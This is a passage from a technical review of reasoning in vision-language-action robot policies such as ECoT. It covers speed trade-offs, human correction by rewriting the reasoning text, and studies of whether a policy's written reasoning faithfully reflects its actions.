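The 63-point gap between ERVLA and ECoT is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because ERVLA also has a newer base model, a different way of producing actions and much more training data. A version of ERVLA trained without reasoning text is a better comparison. It scored 70.8%, which suggests that training on reasoning added 16 points, even though the policy wrote none during the test. Reasoning text did not help by itself, since a version trained on it without the choice branch scored only 61.9%.

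The real-robot tests covered 20 tasks with five trials each. ECoT succeeded in 24% of trials, π0.5 in 53% and ERVLA in 55%, so ERVLA led π0.5 by about two trials. On instructions that needed interpretation, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", ECoT succeeded in 10%, π0.5 in 31% and ERVLA in 42%, but ERVLA's lead over π0.5 was still only about three trials. ERVLA's results show that a policy can do well without writing, but not that writing would have made it worse.

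### Vectors, switches and commercial robots

Another way to save time is to keep the intermediate steps without putting them into words. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaces about 250 tokens of text with six vectors, lists of numbers that the model passes to itself. A teacher model first learns to write reasoning, and a score for each attempt separates good reasoning from bad. A student model then learns vectors from which a small language model can reconstruct the good reasoning, though the robot can run without that language model.

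A 3-billion-parameter model that reasons in vectors took 89.3% less time per decision than an earlier 7-billion-parameter model that reasons in text, and it succeeded more often on the simulated robot tasks tested. Part of the saving comes from its smaller size, but it was still seven times as fast as a text-reasoning model of the same size. RHYu2233 reports a similar result on LIBERO-90, where a companion model that reasons in vectors scored 89.1% and was about nine times as fast as the text version. The drawback is that people can't read the reasoning directly.

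A policy could also write text only when a task is hard. Zawalski and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model learn to pick the reasoning steps it needs. ERVLA can already turn the text on or off through a marker in its input, but the model can't set the marker itself. Its developers list reasoning that adapts to the situation as future work.

Commercial developers still use text. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics 1.5 describes a model that alternates between actions and reasoning in natural language. Physical Intelligence's report on π0.5, from the same year, describes a policy that writes a short subtask, then generates the motion with a separate module, so it writes far less than an ECoT policy.

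## Using the reasoning to inspect and correct the robot

An ECoT policy generates text stating which object the robot is heading for and which way it will move, and a person can check and change this text. Policies that skip the text at run time are faster, but they leave nothing to read when the robot fails.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Zawalski and colleagues describe a trial in which a robot told to pick up a screwdriver reached for a hammer. The movement alone could mean that the policy misread the instruction, confused the two tools, or recognized the screwdriver but steered to the wrong place. In its reasoning chain, however, the policy had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver, so an engineer would look first at how it recognizes tools, and only later at its planning or its control of the arm.

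The text can also show that the policy got a difficult step right. In one successful trial, the instruction mentioned "the leftmost object", and the policy restated the task, naming the object as a pink toy. The frozen-box version also predicts future gripper positions, which show an operator roughly where the arm is about to go.

The team warn that reading the chain is not a "bullet-proof" way to explain failures, because the policy could write one plan and act on another. They found that the text often correlated strongly with the robot's actions, but they give examples rather than a rate. Some correlation would appear even if the text had no influence on the actions, because the two agree in the training data. Whatever made the policy mistake the hammer for a screwdriver could have caused the wrong label and the wrong movement separately.

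One way to find out is to change the text and see whether the robot does something different.

### Correcting the robot by rewriting its text

The team did this to test whether people could correct the robot in ordinary language. Earlier systems that accepted spoken or written corrections needed special designs and training for the purpose, and ECoT had neither. The procedure had four steps:

1. A person watches the robot and may interrupt once per trial to say what is wrong, for example "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!"
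2. ChatGPT receives the task, the policy's latest reasoning chain, the person's comment, and five worked examples of turning a comment into a chain.
3. ChatGPT writes a corrected chain, from the restated task down to the next movement.
4. The policy takes this chain as its own and acts on it for five steps.

One of these corrections concerned the white cup mentioned earlier, which the policy had wrongly described as below the arm. A suitable correction would keep the plan and the subtask but change the end of the reasoning to "The cup is in front of the gripper. Move forward." The prompt describes the scene to ChatGPT only in words and coordinates, so ChatGPT has to rely on the person's account of where things are. The prompt also contains no instruction to produce new object boxes or a new gripper position.

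The team tested this on three of their hardest tasks: putting the mushroom in the cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that isn't yellow. ECoT succeeded in 32% of trials without help and 80% with one correction.

OpenVLA and RT-2-X also received one correction per trial. They write no reasoning, so ChatGPT worked the person's comment into their instruction instead. Neither policy benefited as much as ECoT, probably because ECoT had trained on millions of examples in which a phrase such as "move forward" came just before a matching action. The other two had trained mostly on short task descriptions, few of which resemble an instruction with the screwdriver's location or a command to open the gripper now.

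The 80% is the success rate of a robot and a person working together. Someone has to watch the robot, notice the error in time and describe it correctly. The person can also see the table, so we can't tell from the experiment how much reading the chain helped them, as opposed to watching the arm. The correction is also temporary, because the policy goes back to writing its own text after five steps. Since nobody retrains it, it may repeat the mistake later in the same trial or in the next one.

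Still, a gain of 48 points would be hard to explain if the policy ignored its text. The interruption alone probably didn't cause the gain, because the other two policies were also interrupted and gained less.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy actually chooses its actions. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write the text may improve a policy even if the policy later chooses its actions without using what it writes. So ECoT's higher success rates don't establish that its text reliably explains the robot's actions.

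Their own evidence comes from comparing two versions of Alpamayo, a self-driving model that writes its reasoning before it plans a path. One had learned only from annotated demonstrations, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. The second version often planned a better path even when its explanation was no better, or was worse. The link between reasoning quality and driving quality was weak and inconclusive.

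In another test, they used an image generator to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to driving scenes. A model they had trained only to plan accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist, but it planned a path in which the car sped up.

Checking whether the words match the motion would catch this kind of error. But Foutter and colleagues show that such consistency is necessary for faithfulness and not sufficient, because a policy could write "slow down" and brake for a reason that never passed through the text. Their strict definition therefore asks what happens when someone overwrites the reasoning. If "keep lane" becomes "turn right", the planned path has to turn right, even if the image suggests going straight. In the notation used earlier, with r_K for the last step of the reasoning, this requires

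p(a | r, o, l) = p(a | r_K)

so that the image and the instruction affect the action only through the text. An ECoT policy could hardly meet this standard and still work well, because it needs the image to judge how far to move. A more realistic standard for ECoT is that the text should decide which object the robot goes for and in which direction, while the image supplies the detail.

The researchers also trained a driving model to be more consistent, rewarding it when a second model, Pinocchio, gave its outputs high scores. Pinocchio scored whether each part of the reasoning followed from the part before it and whether the path matched the reasoning. On held-out scenes from Germany, 61% of the driving model's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its path error was about 4% larger. Gemini rated the consistency of these outputs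 and had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so part of the gain may reflect how Gemini in particular rates consistency. In 66 scenes with inserted hazards, the driving model both recognized the hazard and responded to it properly in about five (7.6%), compared with about three for Alpamayo.

### Forcing the robot to act early

Duan and colleagues measured faithfulness on ECoT policies that they had fine-tuned for LIBERO. They let the policy write only the first *i* fields of its reasoning, forced it to output an action, and compared this with the action it chose after the full text:

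AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Here A is the final action, Aᵢ is the early one, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between their seven numbers. Suppose the final action moves the gripper 0.0125 left and 0.010 down, while the early one moves it 0.0100 left and 0.004 down. If the other five numbers match, the distance is 0.0025 + 0.006 = 0.0085. A larger distance suggests that the action depends more on the text the policy had not yet written.

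Fast ECoT, the accelerated version by Duan and colleagues, scored about as high as ordinary ECoT for most fields. The asynchronous version generally scored lower, probably because its actions rely on older text. When the policy was forced to act before writing anything, its action was notably close to the one it chose after full reasoning. Duan and colleagues suggest that this ability comes from OpenVLA, the model it was built from, which had learned to act without reasoning.

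The distance doesn't prove whether the policy uses its text. It may be small even if the policy uses the text, because correct text and a clear image may point to the same action. It may also be large because the unfamiliar format of half a chain might disturb the policy's action. The fine-tuning included no reasoning dropout, so it gave the policy no practice in acting after a partial chain.

### When the plan is right and the action is wrong

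A robot can also write a correct plan and then fail to follow it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a policy based on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. It writes a plan that covers what it has done so far and what it must do next, then generates a sequence of actions. On familiar LIBERO tasks, its plans were all correct, and most failures happened because the actions didn't match the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

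They call this mismatch a lack of faithfulness, but their definition is broader than the one above because it compares the plan with the outcome. If a robot reaches for the soup because of its plan and then drops it, that also counts as a mismatch, even though the plan accurately described what the robot was trying to do. For an operator, both cases mean that a correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct result.

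The remedy, SEAL, needs no retraining. After the policy writes its next step, it generates ten action sequences for that step. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, judges from the predicted final image whether the step has been achieved. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94 to 97% of trials on familiar tasks, where the researchers reported an 8% gain from checking. Checking mattered more on new combinations of familiar skills, such as putting away in a basket two objects that had never appeared together in an instruction. On these tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to ten raised success by 15%. With a different background and camera position, SEAL succeeded in 45% of trials, over 17 points more than the next best method.

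These results are for simulated robots, and a copy of the test simulator predicted the outcomes. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and the predictions would be less accurate. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially about fine contact between the gripper and an object. SEAL only checks actions against the plan, so it can't help when the plan names the wrong object.

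### Restoring the right text under a wrong instruction

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, made the instruction and the reasoning conflict. They tested DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy that writes a paragraph of reasoning before every ten actions, in LIBERO-Goal. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the image doesn't reveal the task and the policy has to learn it from words.

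The researchers changed the object names in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the policy wrote its own reasoning from this wrong instruction. In another, they replaced that reasoning with the reasoning the same policy writes for the current image when given the correct instruction. They ran 600 trials per condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
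|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Wrong | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct text restored | 59.3% |

Restoring the text recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost with the wrong instruction, and success rose on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. Nothing else in the policy's input specified the right goal, so the actions must have depended on the text's content. This also means that wrong text can mislead the robot.

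Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success with the restored text would fall 5 to 15 points short of the normal rate, but it fell 38 points short. The policy may have still followed the wrong instruction some of the time, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted its actions. The researchers also inserted the text through a slightly different route from the one the policy normally uses, which could have changed the size of the effect.

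*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), however, reports that replacing the reasoning of the same policy, DeepThinkVLA, did not significantly change task success. The uncertainty ranges allow for a true effect of at most about 10 points in either direction. The replacements did change the robot's movements, but not in the intended direction, even though the policy had been trained with reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions more closely to its reasoning.

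The difference may come from whether the instruction names the goal. Trinh and colleagues gave the policy the right goal only in the reasoning. When the instruction already names the goal, better reasoning helps less. If so, editing the text would work better for telling a robot what to aim for than for adjusting how it moves.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, trained driving and manipulation policies to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. These policies did better than ones that reasoned first, but the two kinds also learned differently, so the order at run time may not be the only reason. A person can still read an explanation that comes after the action, but editing it can't change that action.

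Only some of this evidence comes from ECoT policies. Zawalski and colleagues used them in their correction experiment, Duan and colleagues in their early-action measure, and Chen and colleagues in their test on a real arm, where success fell when they switched off the text. These results indicate that ECoT's text influences its actions, although the policy can often act without it. The studies of plans that the robot fails to carry out, and of correct text under a wrong instruction, used other policies in simulation, and Foutter and colleagues studied driving. These findings show what can happen when a policy writes text before acting, but the effects may be much larger or smaller in ECoT.

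### Separating the reasoner from the controller

A different design makes the text harder to bypass. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. A reasoner takes the task and the image and writes a command. A separate low-level policy produces the actions from the image and that command. It doesn't receive the original task or the reasoning behind the command, so it can't use them in place of the command.

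The commands can name a whole task or a subtask ("reach for the carrot"), describe a motion ("move left"), list pixels for the gripper to follow, specify a position in the image, or combine these forms. To teach the low-level policy to follow all these kinds of command, the team used software to expand the 38,000 task descriptions in Bridge V2 into nearly 2 million commands.

This lets a person correct the robot without having ChatGPT rewrite a chain. The person types a new command and can click on the image to fill in a position. Specifying a position would help with the screwdriver from the first example, because a policy that can't tell a screwdriver from a hammer may still be able to "grasp the object at [x, y]".

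When people could use any type of command, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials on a set of Bridge tasks. They could intervene repeatedly, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands so that they couldn't steer every movement. This result isn't directly comparable with ECoT's 80%, which came from different tasks and a single correction. When people could use only one type of command, positions and gripper paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, and motions worked best for spatial relations. Every type did better than giving the robot only the task, which supports the idea that OpenVLA and RT-2-X gained less from corrections because the corrections had to go through the task instruction.

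The robot can also work without a person. The team trained a reasoner to explain what the robot should do and then issue a command, which the low-level policy follows for five steps. This combination outperformed ECoT on the Bridge tasks with the same demonstrations. As with ECoT, Gemini wrote the reasoner's training examples after the demonstrations, and an explanation may not be the real cause of the command that follows it. But the command is now a separate input that a person can read, replace and test.

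In a second version, Gemini 3.0 acted as the reasoner without robot training. It received earlier images and commands, so it could detect when a command had failed and try another type. On multi-step tasks, it made more progress when it could choose among all command types than when it could only name subtasks.

In one of these tasks, the robot was supposed to put a hammer on a towel but reached for a mushroom instead. Gemini detected the mistake from the images and sent the command "move right and up to the hammer handle". When the team limited Gemini to subtask commands, it could still detect such a mistake but could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again.
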